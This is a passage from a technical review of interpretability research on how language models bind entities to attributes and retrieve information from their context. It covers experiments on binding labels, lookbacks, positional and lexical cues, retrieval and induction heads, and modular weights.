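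If this is right, the vectors at each word should contain all the information the model needs about that word and its label. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B by replacing the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in another prompt, say "Italy", while holding the activations for the rest of the text fixed. The model then answered questions about Alice as if the text had contained "Italy" instead of "France", and its answers about Bob did not change.

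The account also predicts that a vector's location should not matter as long as it keeps its label. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the vectors for Alice and Bob appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Doing the same to the two countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general bias towards countries that come later, regardless of who lives there. This bias seems to operate alongside the labels.

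The label also seems to be a separate vector that the model adds to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the activation at attribute a (a country) in pair k, $f_A(a)$ represents the word, and $b_A(k)$ is the label. A matching formula applies to the people. To estimate the difference between two labels, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first. The word representations cancel out, leaving the difference between the labels. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the labels without changing the words.

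The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs.

| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The measure compares only the two answers the prompt makes possible, so a model that had lost the information would score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that the model reliably gave the other person's answer. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The address therefore changed independently of the item, as in the small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained.

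The labels are partly interchangeable between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the labels with differences estimated from the same task or another one. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the same task, 0.87 with those from prompts that list all the entities before any of the attributes, and 0.71 with those from questions about coloured shapes. The least compatible task, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave 0.47, compared with 0.33 for chance. The replacement worked better in larger models. However, they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of these labels, which they call direct binding.

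A model can also confuse labels that are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs artificial labels that were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%. It answered reliably when the labels were further apart, including when they were new combinations of the natural ones. A long list needs many labels, so if they have to share a limited range, neighbouring ones will be harder to distinguish.

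### Order as a label

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for what distinguishes one label from another. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's name in this final phrase and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors were arranged along one direction in the order the boxes were listed. Dai and colleagues call this order an *ordering identifier*.

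They then moved the vector for the first box along that direction. One step made the model answer "stone", the content of the second box, and further steps generally moved the answer down the list, though not always by exactly one place. In one prompt, where the remaining objects were a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, steps one to six gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and missing the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed length may stay within one range or jump over the next.

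The direction encodes order in the list rather than the number of tokens before a word. Putting filler such as "I see that" at the start of the prompt shifts every later token without changing the order of the boxes. The vectors' values along the direction correlated strongly with order but hardly correlated with the length of the filler. The result is therefore compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the vectors hardly matters, because a vector can keep the label "second" wherever it is.

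An item's order does not by itself establish what it belongs with. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts to keep the objects and boxes in the same order but remove any stated connection between them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering identifiers of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. In the original prompts, order can serve as a binding because the first object is always in the first box. When prompts put several objects in one box, objects and their own boxes still tended to lie closer along the direction than other combinations did, which suggests some adjustment for the actual pairs. Dai and colleagues studied only the vectors in the question, so they could not determine how the model produces the labels in the list or which components read them.

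*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace for relational bindings that largely kept its structure when the experimenters shuffled the text. Steering activations within that subspace still changed the models' answers when the text was shuffled. This result is further evidence that researchers can manipulate bindings through a small part of the activations.

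### Lookbacks: an address and a pointer

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced these labels from the text to the answer. Their stories have two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. If neither character can see the other's actions, the correct answer is "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup and "unknown" for her belief about the bottle.

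Prakash and colleagues found a repeated pattern that they call a *lookback*:

1. The model forms a reference at one token, such as "second character" at "Carla".
2. It copies the reference to a later token in the story, where the copy acts as an *address*. The same token also holds a *payload*, the information that the model may need later.
3. When the question comes, the model copies the same reference to a token there. This copy is the *pointer*.
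4. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The match directs attention to the right token, and the head brings back the payload.

An induction head also matches a query with a label stored beside an item, but it copies the earlier token's identity only to the token that follows. A lookback copies one reference to two places. This allows the model to store information before the question appears and fetch it only if needed.

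The model answers a question about Carla and the cup in two lookbacks, first retrieving the location of the answer and then the answer itself. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer "second character, second object" matches an address at "coffee", where the payload is "second drink". In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee".

The experiments used three models that could do the task. The table gives their average accuracy over ten sets of 100 stories.

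| Model | Characters cannot see each other | Story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Many other models did much worse, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 72% and 31%. Each intervention used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe how these models reach correct answers and provide little evidence about their errors.

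The answer lookback gave particularly clear results in Llama-3-70B. Suppose the original story is the one above, with "coffee" as the answer, and in a second story Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the second story's run into the original story's run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Neither prompt has that answer on its own, but "beer" is the first drink in the original story, where the pointer from the second story should lead.

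To find the addresses, they took a version of the story with the two sentences swapped and copied its vectors at "beer" and "coffee" onto the same words in the original. This left the words unchanged but reversed their labels. The model then answered with the other drink, most consistently when the vectors were copied in layers 33 to 38.

Prakash and colleagues ran a stricter test by changing the reference at its source. They swapped the ordering identifiers at the characters and containers while keeping the vectors at the drinks fixed. This changed the pointer but not the address, and the model chose the other drink. When they let the vectors at the drinks update as well, the effect largely disappeared, as the account predicts, because both copies then came from the altered reference and still matched. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

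When a story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model also has to update what Bob knows about Carla's cup. The evidence suggests that it uses another lookback, with the address at the sentence about who can see whom. Replacing only the vectors in that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, while replacing only those in the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced, presumably because replacing one left the address and pointer mismatched. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is the ordering identifier of the observed character.

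They found the same pattern of results in the other two models, and preliminary signs of it in BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs. The information lay in different subspaces in BigToM, so a model may reuse the procedure without using the same internal code for every kind of story. All three models could handle stories with three characters, containers and drinks when the characters could not see each other, and Qwen used the same lookbacks there. None of the models reliably handled these larger stories when some characters could see others.

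Without the visibility sentences, the task mainly tests binding, because the model only has to look up what each character did. The task also has only two sets of items, so each set is either first or last, and retrieving a set by its order works best in those positions.

### One exchange, three possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied lists of up to 20 groups and distinguished three ways to retrieve an entity:

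- *Positional* retrieval uses the group's place in the list, such as "the second group".
- *Lexical* retrieval uses the entity in the question. Asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the group that contains Ann.
- *Reflexive* retrieval uses a pointer that came from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism works around the attention mask, which prevents the vector at each token from drawing on later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot draw on "tea", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a record of tea at Tim's name. The vector at "tea" can draw on "Tim", however, so the model can copy a pointer to Tim there as it reads. When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to Tim.

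In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts such as these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Researchers ran the model on a counterfactual prompt, saved the final token's residual stream just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The later layers then had to search the original list using the counterfactual prompt's cues.

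| What the inserted vector specifies | Where it leads in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| The group containing Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| The token "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim loves tea | tea |

A single exchange can therefore show which mechanism had the most influence. If the two prompts had listed the same pairs in the same order, all three mechanisms would have produced the same answer, Ann's drink, and the experiment could not have distinguished between them.

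### Position becomes unreliable in the middle

The most detailed results come from gemma-2-2b-it, a model with two billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups with three entities each. One group might describe John performing rock music on the piano. When the inserted vector pointed to a group near the beginning or end of the list, the model mostly followed the positional cue. When it pointed to a group in the middle, that cue explained only about 20% of the model's answers.

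Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions exactly. They clustered around the group that the positional cue specified and became less common further away. A cue for the tenth group might produce the entity in the ninth or eleventh. Linear classifiers could easily identify the first and last groups from the internal vectors, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased with the number of groups. This overlap probably explains the near misses. The same problem appeared when Feng and Steinhardt placed two labels too close together.

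The lexical and reflexive cues were sharper, each mainly raising the score of a single entity, and they had more influence in the middle of the list. The model relied mostly on the reflexive cue when the answer came first in its group, mostly on the lexical cue when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle. This pattern fits the explanation based on the attention mask.

The cues also affected each other, so the model does not simply select one mechanism for each prompt. When the lexical cue pointed to a group near the one the positional cue specified, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. A nearby reflexive cue weakened the lexical contribution.

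The overall pattern was similar in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on ten tasks. The positional cue was more effective in larger Qwen models. Varying the wording of the groups made little difference.

Adding groups also lengthens the prompt, so either change could have weakened the positional cue. To separate the two, the researchers added filler to prompts with 3 to 19 groups to match the length of the 20-group prompts. The results stayed close to those for the same number of groups without filler. Within this range, the number of competing groups mattered more than prompt length.

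### Separating a pointer from the answer

In the Ann and Joe example, if the model answers "pie" after the exchange, the inserted vector may have contained either a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the counterfactual prompt so that Ann loved cod, which does not appear in the original list.

The model should say "cod" if the vector contains the answer itself, but not if it contains a pointer to "cod", because the original text has no such token to retrieve. At the layer just before retrieval, the model did not give the absent answer, which is evidence for a pointer.

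The model may also have had "cod" as its answer but suppressed any word missing from the prompt. To test this, the researchers repeated the exchange one layer later, when retrieval had begun. The model then gave the answer missing from the prompt, so it was not suppressing every missing word. In another test, they left the answer in the original text but blocked the final token from attending to it. This also stopped the pointer from working, but blocking attention after the model had retrieved the answer did not prevent the model from giving it.

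When the targets of both the lexical and reflexive cues were removed, the model relied on position, and its answers were scattered around the group that the positional cue specified. The mechanisms can therefore compensate for each other, although the positional one is a poor substitute in the middle of a list.

### How well a mixture predicts the answers

To test whether three cues were enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the language model's choices. It gives the entity in group i a score of

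$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, respectively. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ varies with the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a fixed amount to one group only. For example, if the cues point to groups 10, 3 and 16, groups 9 and 11 get part of the positional score, but groups 2 and 15 get nothing from the lexical or reflexive cues.

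With 20 groups, the three cues can point to 20³ = 8,000 combinations of groups. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the weights and the curve's width to 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing.

They measured the fit with *Jensen-Shannon similarity*, which compares two probability distributions. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no outcomes in common. The scores below are averages over the three positions the answer can have in its group.

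| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three cues | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position exact instead of blurred | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive cues only | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

These scores, including 0.95 for the formula and 0.44 for position, come from gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. They measure how closely the predicted probabilities match the language model's, not the percentage of individual answers predicted correctly. If the model gives 20% of its probability to the group that the positional cue specifies, a prediction that puts all its probability there still has a similarity of about 0.39. An equal guess can score higher because it gives some probability to every group the model might choose.

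The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 also understates how useful position is. Exact position scores badly partly because it doesn't allow for near misses. Spreading the prediction over nearby positions raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76 without the other cues. Adding the lexical and reflexive cues raises it further to 0.95, so the evidence still favours a mixture over position alone.

Removing one cue at a time confirms that the answer's position in its group affects how much each cue matters. When the answer came first, removing the lexical cue lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.94, while removing the reflexive cue lowered it to 0.69. When the answer came last, removing the lexical cue lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive cue lowered it only to 0.92.

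The full formula also scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a sports task and on both tasks with qwen2.5-7b-it, after the researchers refitted it in each case. This supports the form of the mixture, although the weights may differ between tasks and models. The data come from interventions that made the cues disagree, so they show how the model resolves conflicts of a kind that ordinary prompts rarely contain.

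### Filler text and information lost in the middle

Real documents usually have other text between the facts a reader needs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated this by adding filler sentences that contain no entities to bind, as in "Ann loves ale, this is a known fact, Joe loves jam". They inserted up to 500 tokens between groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens.

The balance of cues in gemma-2-2b-it changed little when filler made the prompt ten times longer. With still more filler, the lexical cue weakened. A slightly larger share of answers fell at or near the group that the positional cue specified, but those answers became more scattered. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

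Language models often use information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near either end, a problem known as *lost in the middle*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weaker lexical cue and a noisier positional cue might together explain it. They also note that people similarly remember first and last items better.

The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment shows how the cues changed as the researchers added filler, but not that restoring the lexical cue would prevent the errors. The loss of positional information was also uneven, affecting most of the first half and not just the centre. If this loss is the main cause of the errors, performance in similar prompts should be worst soon after the first group. Tests on natural documents would also have to allow for repeated names and related facts, which the researchers deliberately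 left out of the filler.

### Agreement between imperfect cues

A model can retrieve an entity reliably even when no single cue is reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional cue agree with the reflexive cue when the answer came first in its group, and with the lexical cue when the answer came last. In both cases, gemma-2-2b-it consistently chose the entity that the two cues specified. In normal prompts, all three cues agree, which may be why the positional account seemed sufficient in earlier experiments with short lists.

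This is structured retrieval, because researchers can redirect each cue and predict which stored item the model will choose. The model combines several cues rather than using a single exact address, and one of them often leads to a neighbouring group. The bias towards later items that Feng and Steinhardt found can also change which item the model chooses, even when the bindings stay the same.

The cues appear to use partly separate routes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked gemma-2-2b-it questions such as "What is in Box Q?", where the answer comes before the box in the text and the reflexive cue matters most. Accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from "Q" in the question to the earlier "Q" and the token after it. For questions such as "Which box is the ball in?", which depend more on the lexical cue, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from "ball" to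 every entity in the list, even in all layers.

The lexical cue can come directly from the word in the question, so it does not need this earlier step. The experiment shows that reflexive retrieval can fail while lexical retrieval still works. To show that each can work without the other, researchers would also need an intervention that disables lexical retrieval and leaves reflexive retrieval intact.

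## Attention heads that copy from the context

The entity experiments changed the cues that a model uses to find an item. Other researchers have studied the attention heads that retrieve the item, asking how many there are and whether a model can answer without them.

### Scoring heads by what they copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. They checked that the models could not answer from memory. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

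While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for copying a token if it attends most strongly to a token in the needle and the model is writing that same token. The head's *retrieval score* is

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at ten different depths.

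They called a head a *retrieval head* if its average exceeded 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, which they summarise as under 5%. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Further training for chat or longer texts changed the scores little, and a base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its further-trained versions.

The score gives credit for copying that does not depend on the question. Once the model has written "eat", an induction head can find "eat" in the needle, attend to the next token and get credit for "a", then for "sandwich". In a ten-token answer, only the first token has to depend on the question, so a head that merely continues repeated phrases could score close to 0.9. Wu and colleagues see a resemblance to induction heads but regard retrieval heads as a different type that redirects information according to the context, and their score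 cannot establish that difference.

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Ablation gives stronger evidence that these heads matter. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50, about 5% of all heads, scores on the needle test fell below 50 in every model. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

The answers got worse gradually. With only the strongest heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more disabled, it gave false answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. These answers were still fluent, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval.

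The effect was smaller on more realistic questions. Using Mistral-7B-Instruct and recent news articles that the model could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1%, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt performance on maths and exam questions when the model wrote out its reasoning, because it lost track of facts in the question. It had little effect when the model answered the same questions directly, presumably from its weights.

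### Scoring attention from the question

A head that helps a model paraphrase a passage gets no credit under this scoring rule, because the words it attends to differ from the words the model writes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. They measured how much attention each head sends from the question to the passages that contain the answer:

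$$\text{QR}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in D^*}A_h^{i\to j}$$

Here q is the set of tokens in the question, D* is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A_h^{i\to j}$ is the attention weight from i to j. A head that sends an average of 30% of its attention from the question to those passages scores 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B using 70 questions about long chat histories. Disabling the top 32 almost eliminated the model's performance on the needle test, although the ranking did not use that test. Disabling the top 32 under the original score reduced performance much less. The two sets had only eight heads in common, while two random sets of that size would share about one.

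The two scores measure attention at different times, which may explain part of this result. The original score measures it while the model writes, and the newer one while the model reads the question. If the heads selected by the newer score locate the passage and other heads then copy from it, disabling the locating heads leaves nothing to copy, while disabling some of the copying heads leaves others that can still copy. To test this, an experimenter would have to trace information from the locating heads to the copying heads.

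A model can also answer wrongly after locating the right passage. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of links and asked it to follow a path in which each node had only one way forward. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. In most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but their attention to it fell sharply.

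The softmax makes this kind of dilution likely. In the earlier induction example, the matching label received 99% of the weight against four competitors, but it would receive less than 4% against 10,000. The top 5% is also a loose criterion, since it includes 50 links in a list of 1,000.

Ye and colleagues then made every head attend more to the tokens that the query-focused heads favoured. This improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-input tests by up to 25% in relative terms. The ranking therefore contained useful information that the model had not fully used.

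### Different heads for different tokens

Both scores average over many examples and produce a fixed list of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying rule to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 heads copied at least once.

They measured the turnover with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.28 between successive tokens in this model, so two sets of 13 heads would share about six. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 in the other four models.

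Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the highest-scoring heads. The similarity was 0.35 for the top 20 and 0.12 for the top 100. If only 13 heads are active, a list of 100 that contains all of them has a similarity of only 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that the list contains nearly all of them. These figures suggest that Lin and colleagues are wrong to conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads. The active heads change from token to token, but they seem to come mostly from a stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

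For the ablation, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads copied the next token, disabled those heads, and ran that step again. This did far more damage than disabling as many heads from the fixed list or at random. As they disabled more heads, up to 20, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other retrieval heads became active.

The comparison is biased towards the changing set, because the experimenters chose each head after seeing that it attended to the right token at that step. The result is good evidence that copying depends on the heads active at each step, but weaker evidence that each of these heads performs a function the others cannot.

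### The same rule with common and rare tokens

An induction head is useful for testing the distinction between copying and retrieval because its rule is simple. As a rule about symbols, it should work equally well for any token.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested copying from the context in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. They built prompts from random tokens, such as "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", where the correct continuation is "struction". The models could continue such sequences, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but they did worse when the sequences contained rarer tokens, even though the rule and layout were the same.

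Niu and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning from the prompt is more than memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. We agree that the result is evidence against describing an induction head as a small program that treats all symbols alike, but it does not show that the model is merely completing surface patterns instead of retrieving.

A head compares learned vectors, and a model has had fewer chances to learn good vectors for rare tokens. A poor vector could weaken the match between a rare token's two occurrences, so that frequency affects where the head attends and the head blends the right item with others. Alternatively, the head could attend to the right place, but a separate preference for common tokens could still affect the model's output. Measuring the head's attention and its contribution to the output separately, for common and rare tokens, would distinguish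 the two explanations.

Niu and colleagues also found that, during training, models improved on these and other tasks as they came to represent the answers in a common subspace of the residual stream. This correlation is consistent with a reusable mechanism, but it does not show whether performance on the tasks depends on that subspace.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Many words consist of several tokens, and a model can repeat a word's meaning without repeating its tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction head. *Token induction heads* copy one token at a time, while *concept induction heads* attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word's meaning.

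Models need token heads to copy nonsense, which has no meaning to carry over, and use concept heads to translate words. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

This is good evidence of separability, because the ablation removed the exact wording but left the meaning available. It also clarifies what "copying" means. Both kinds of head must locate a position in the earlier text, but a token head retrieves a particular string, whereas a concept head retrieves something the model can express in different words or in another language. A score that requires the attended token and the written token to be identical will detect token heads but largely miss concept heads.

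### Longer repeats and choices by content

These experiments mostly used artificial prompts. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from novels, each 2,048 tokens long. About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks. Of the rest, about half went to the current token or the 64 before it, and only about 3% went to the tokens that an induction head would copy.

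A few heads in the middle of the model nevertheless gave useful predictions. Oskin looked for heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and tested the rule of predicting whichever token followed that occurrence. He selected 16 *reader heads* using half of the novels, then repeated the selection using the other half. Thirteen heads were selected both times.

These heads attend more strongly to words that follow longer matches with the current text. Suppose a story mentions "the old clock" and later reaches "the old". The earlier "clock" follows a two-token match, whereas a word after "old" in another phrase may follow only a one-token match. The table shows how much attention a word receives when it follows a match, relative to the head's average at the same distance.

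| Heads | One token matches | Two tokens match | Three or more match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by their attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Layer 19, head 8 | 5.3 | 20.5 | 22.7 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

All 13 heads attended much more to two-token matches than to one-token matches, but matching a third token added little. The heads therefore follow a broader rule than the simplest induction head does, but they still rely on repeated text.

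The reader heads could also pick a good earlier occurrence of a word when only that word matched. Oskin compared them with a rule that always picks the earlier occurrence with the longest match. In about 10% of the cases where the heads' rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the longest match was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of these, the words just before the two occurrences differed. After "to pay the", for example, the heads pointed back to "to tell the coach" in the same scene. The unbroken match is only one word long, because "pay" and "tell" differ, so something other than match length must have guided the choice.

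Cases where the longest match is wrong will tend to have little overlap, and Oskin did not measure how common they are in the text as a whole. Still, adding the heads' rule to the best rule based only on the text raised agreement with the model's own next token by about 0.9 percentage points. A learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens did not close the gap.

The heads might be tracking a character or object through the scene, which would be close to structured retrieval, or they might attend more to passages on a similar topic. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so the measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that the model needs the heads.

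A related experiment suggests that the content a head can use depends on distance. Oskin planted an item in a long document with three decoys in the same format. When the question named the item, Mistral-7B answered correctly about 90% of the time from 32,000 tokens away. When the question described the item without using any of its words, models, including one with 70 billion parameters, did about as well from 1,000 tokens away but scored 0% to 16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

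At long range, then, these models seem to need a shared word as the address, which limits how abstract the address can be. Answering still took more than surface completion, because the decoys had the same format and the model had to use the name to select the right item.

### Heads that steer an answer without being necessary

The shape-and-letter experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests more directly whether heads follow an address, by changing what they look for. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" after the prompt "Answer:".

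The researchers paired images that had the same four shapes in different orders and no letters in common. They asked the model about a different shape in each image and kept only the pairs for which it answered both questions correctly. They then took one head's query at the colon from the first run and inserted it into the second run. If the query contains the location of a panel, the model should read the letter in that panel of the second image.

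They ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to decide how many heads to include, and tested the selected heads on 500 new pairs. Replacing the queries of the top 32, which they call *gaze heads*, changed the answer to the predicted letter in 74.0% of cases. Replacing the queries of 32 random heads from the same layers never did. The predicted letter was not the correct answer to either original question, so the heads had not simply carried over an answer.

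In a second set of tests, the researchers left the queries unchanged and blocked attention to the image. The table gives the share of correct answers that remained correct.

| What they blocked from seeing the image | Answers kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| The 32 gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| All tokens between the shape's name and the colon | 96.4% |
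| The 32 gaze heads at the colon and all tokens between | 2.6% |
| Everything except the shape's name and the gaze heads at the colon | 95.1% |
| Everything except the shape's name and 32 random heads at the colon | 4.8% |

The gaze heads are therefore sufficient to read the letter once the model has located the panel, but they are not necessary. The tokens between the shape's name and the colon also read the letter, and the colon can get it from them. A search for other heads at the colon that might replace the blocked ones found none that could redirect more than 5.6% of answers.

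The model can do without the gaze heads, but they can still change its answer. In the first experiment, the answer usually followed the redirected gaze heads, even though the intermediate tokens still held the original letter. The second route seems to matter mainly when the gaze heads return nothing. The model depends much more on a different group of 16 heads, which carry information from the earlier text to the colon. Blocking their attention to that text left only 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% when random heads from the same layers were blocked.

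Other retrieval heads do appear to be necessary. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a spoken six-digit number into a long video and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to report it. They selected the 5% of heads whose attention to the number rose most when the question asked for it. Setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 0%, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 96.9%.

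The two interventions differ in breadth as well as in task. Wang and colleagues removed everything the heads they studied contributed, whereas the first gaze-head test in the table blocked only the heads' attention from a single token to the image. If heads do the same work at several tokens, blocking them at one token may leave the answer intact even when removing them entirely destroys it. A claim that a head is necessary should therefore specify where the experimenters disabled it and which of its inputs or outputs they removed.

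The gaze-head study also allows a comparison between heads chosen by attention and heads chosen by intervention. Earlier work had ranked heads by how much they attended to the part of an image that a model was describing. Of the 32 gaze heads, 23 were in the top 100 of that ranking, so attention was a good way to find candidates. But replacing the queries of all 100 moved 64.2% of answers, compared with 74.0% for the 32 gaze heads. Attention shows which parts of the input a head reads from, and ablation shows whether an answer depends on that head under the conditions tested. The best evidence here that a head retrieves information by address is a correct prediction of the new answer when its query is redirected.

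The gaze heads could find a panel from several kinds of request, but they retrieved little more than a single letter from it. The same 32 heads worked when the question named a colour or an everyday object instead of a shape, and replacing their queries moved about 92% of answers in both cases. When the researchers put three-letter words in the panels and gave only the shape's name and the gaze heads access to the image, the model wrote the full word in 16.1% of cases and only its first letter in 79.9%.

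## Specialised modules and expert routing

The same gaze heads handled several kinds of request, which is reuse on a small scale. To test for reuse between whole tasks, researchers must first find the parts each task uses. Their results have depended on whether they examined single weights, attention heads or larger blocks.

### Finding the weights that a function needs

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights, because two functions can pass signals through the same neuron while using different weights to do the computing. Their method trains a mask over a finished network whose own weights stay frozen. Each weight $w_i$ gets a learned number $l_i$, and the masked network uses

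$$w_i'=b_iw_i,\qquad P(b_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

where $b_i$ is either 0 or 1. At first, the mask keeps each weight with probability 0.9. Training then minimises the error on one chosen function plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $l_i$, which drives each $l_i$ down unless the function needs that weight. The weights that end with a probability above 0.5 form the module. The mask can only keep or remove a weight, since a mask that could also rescale weights might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

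Inverting a mask removes the module it selects and leaves the rest of the network. Csordás and colleagues did this and found that networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers had learned a separate adder for each pair. To check that masks can detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals for both. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. One adder could therefore handle both pairs when the hidden layers received them in the same form, but ordinary training had not produced a shared adder.

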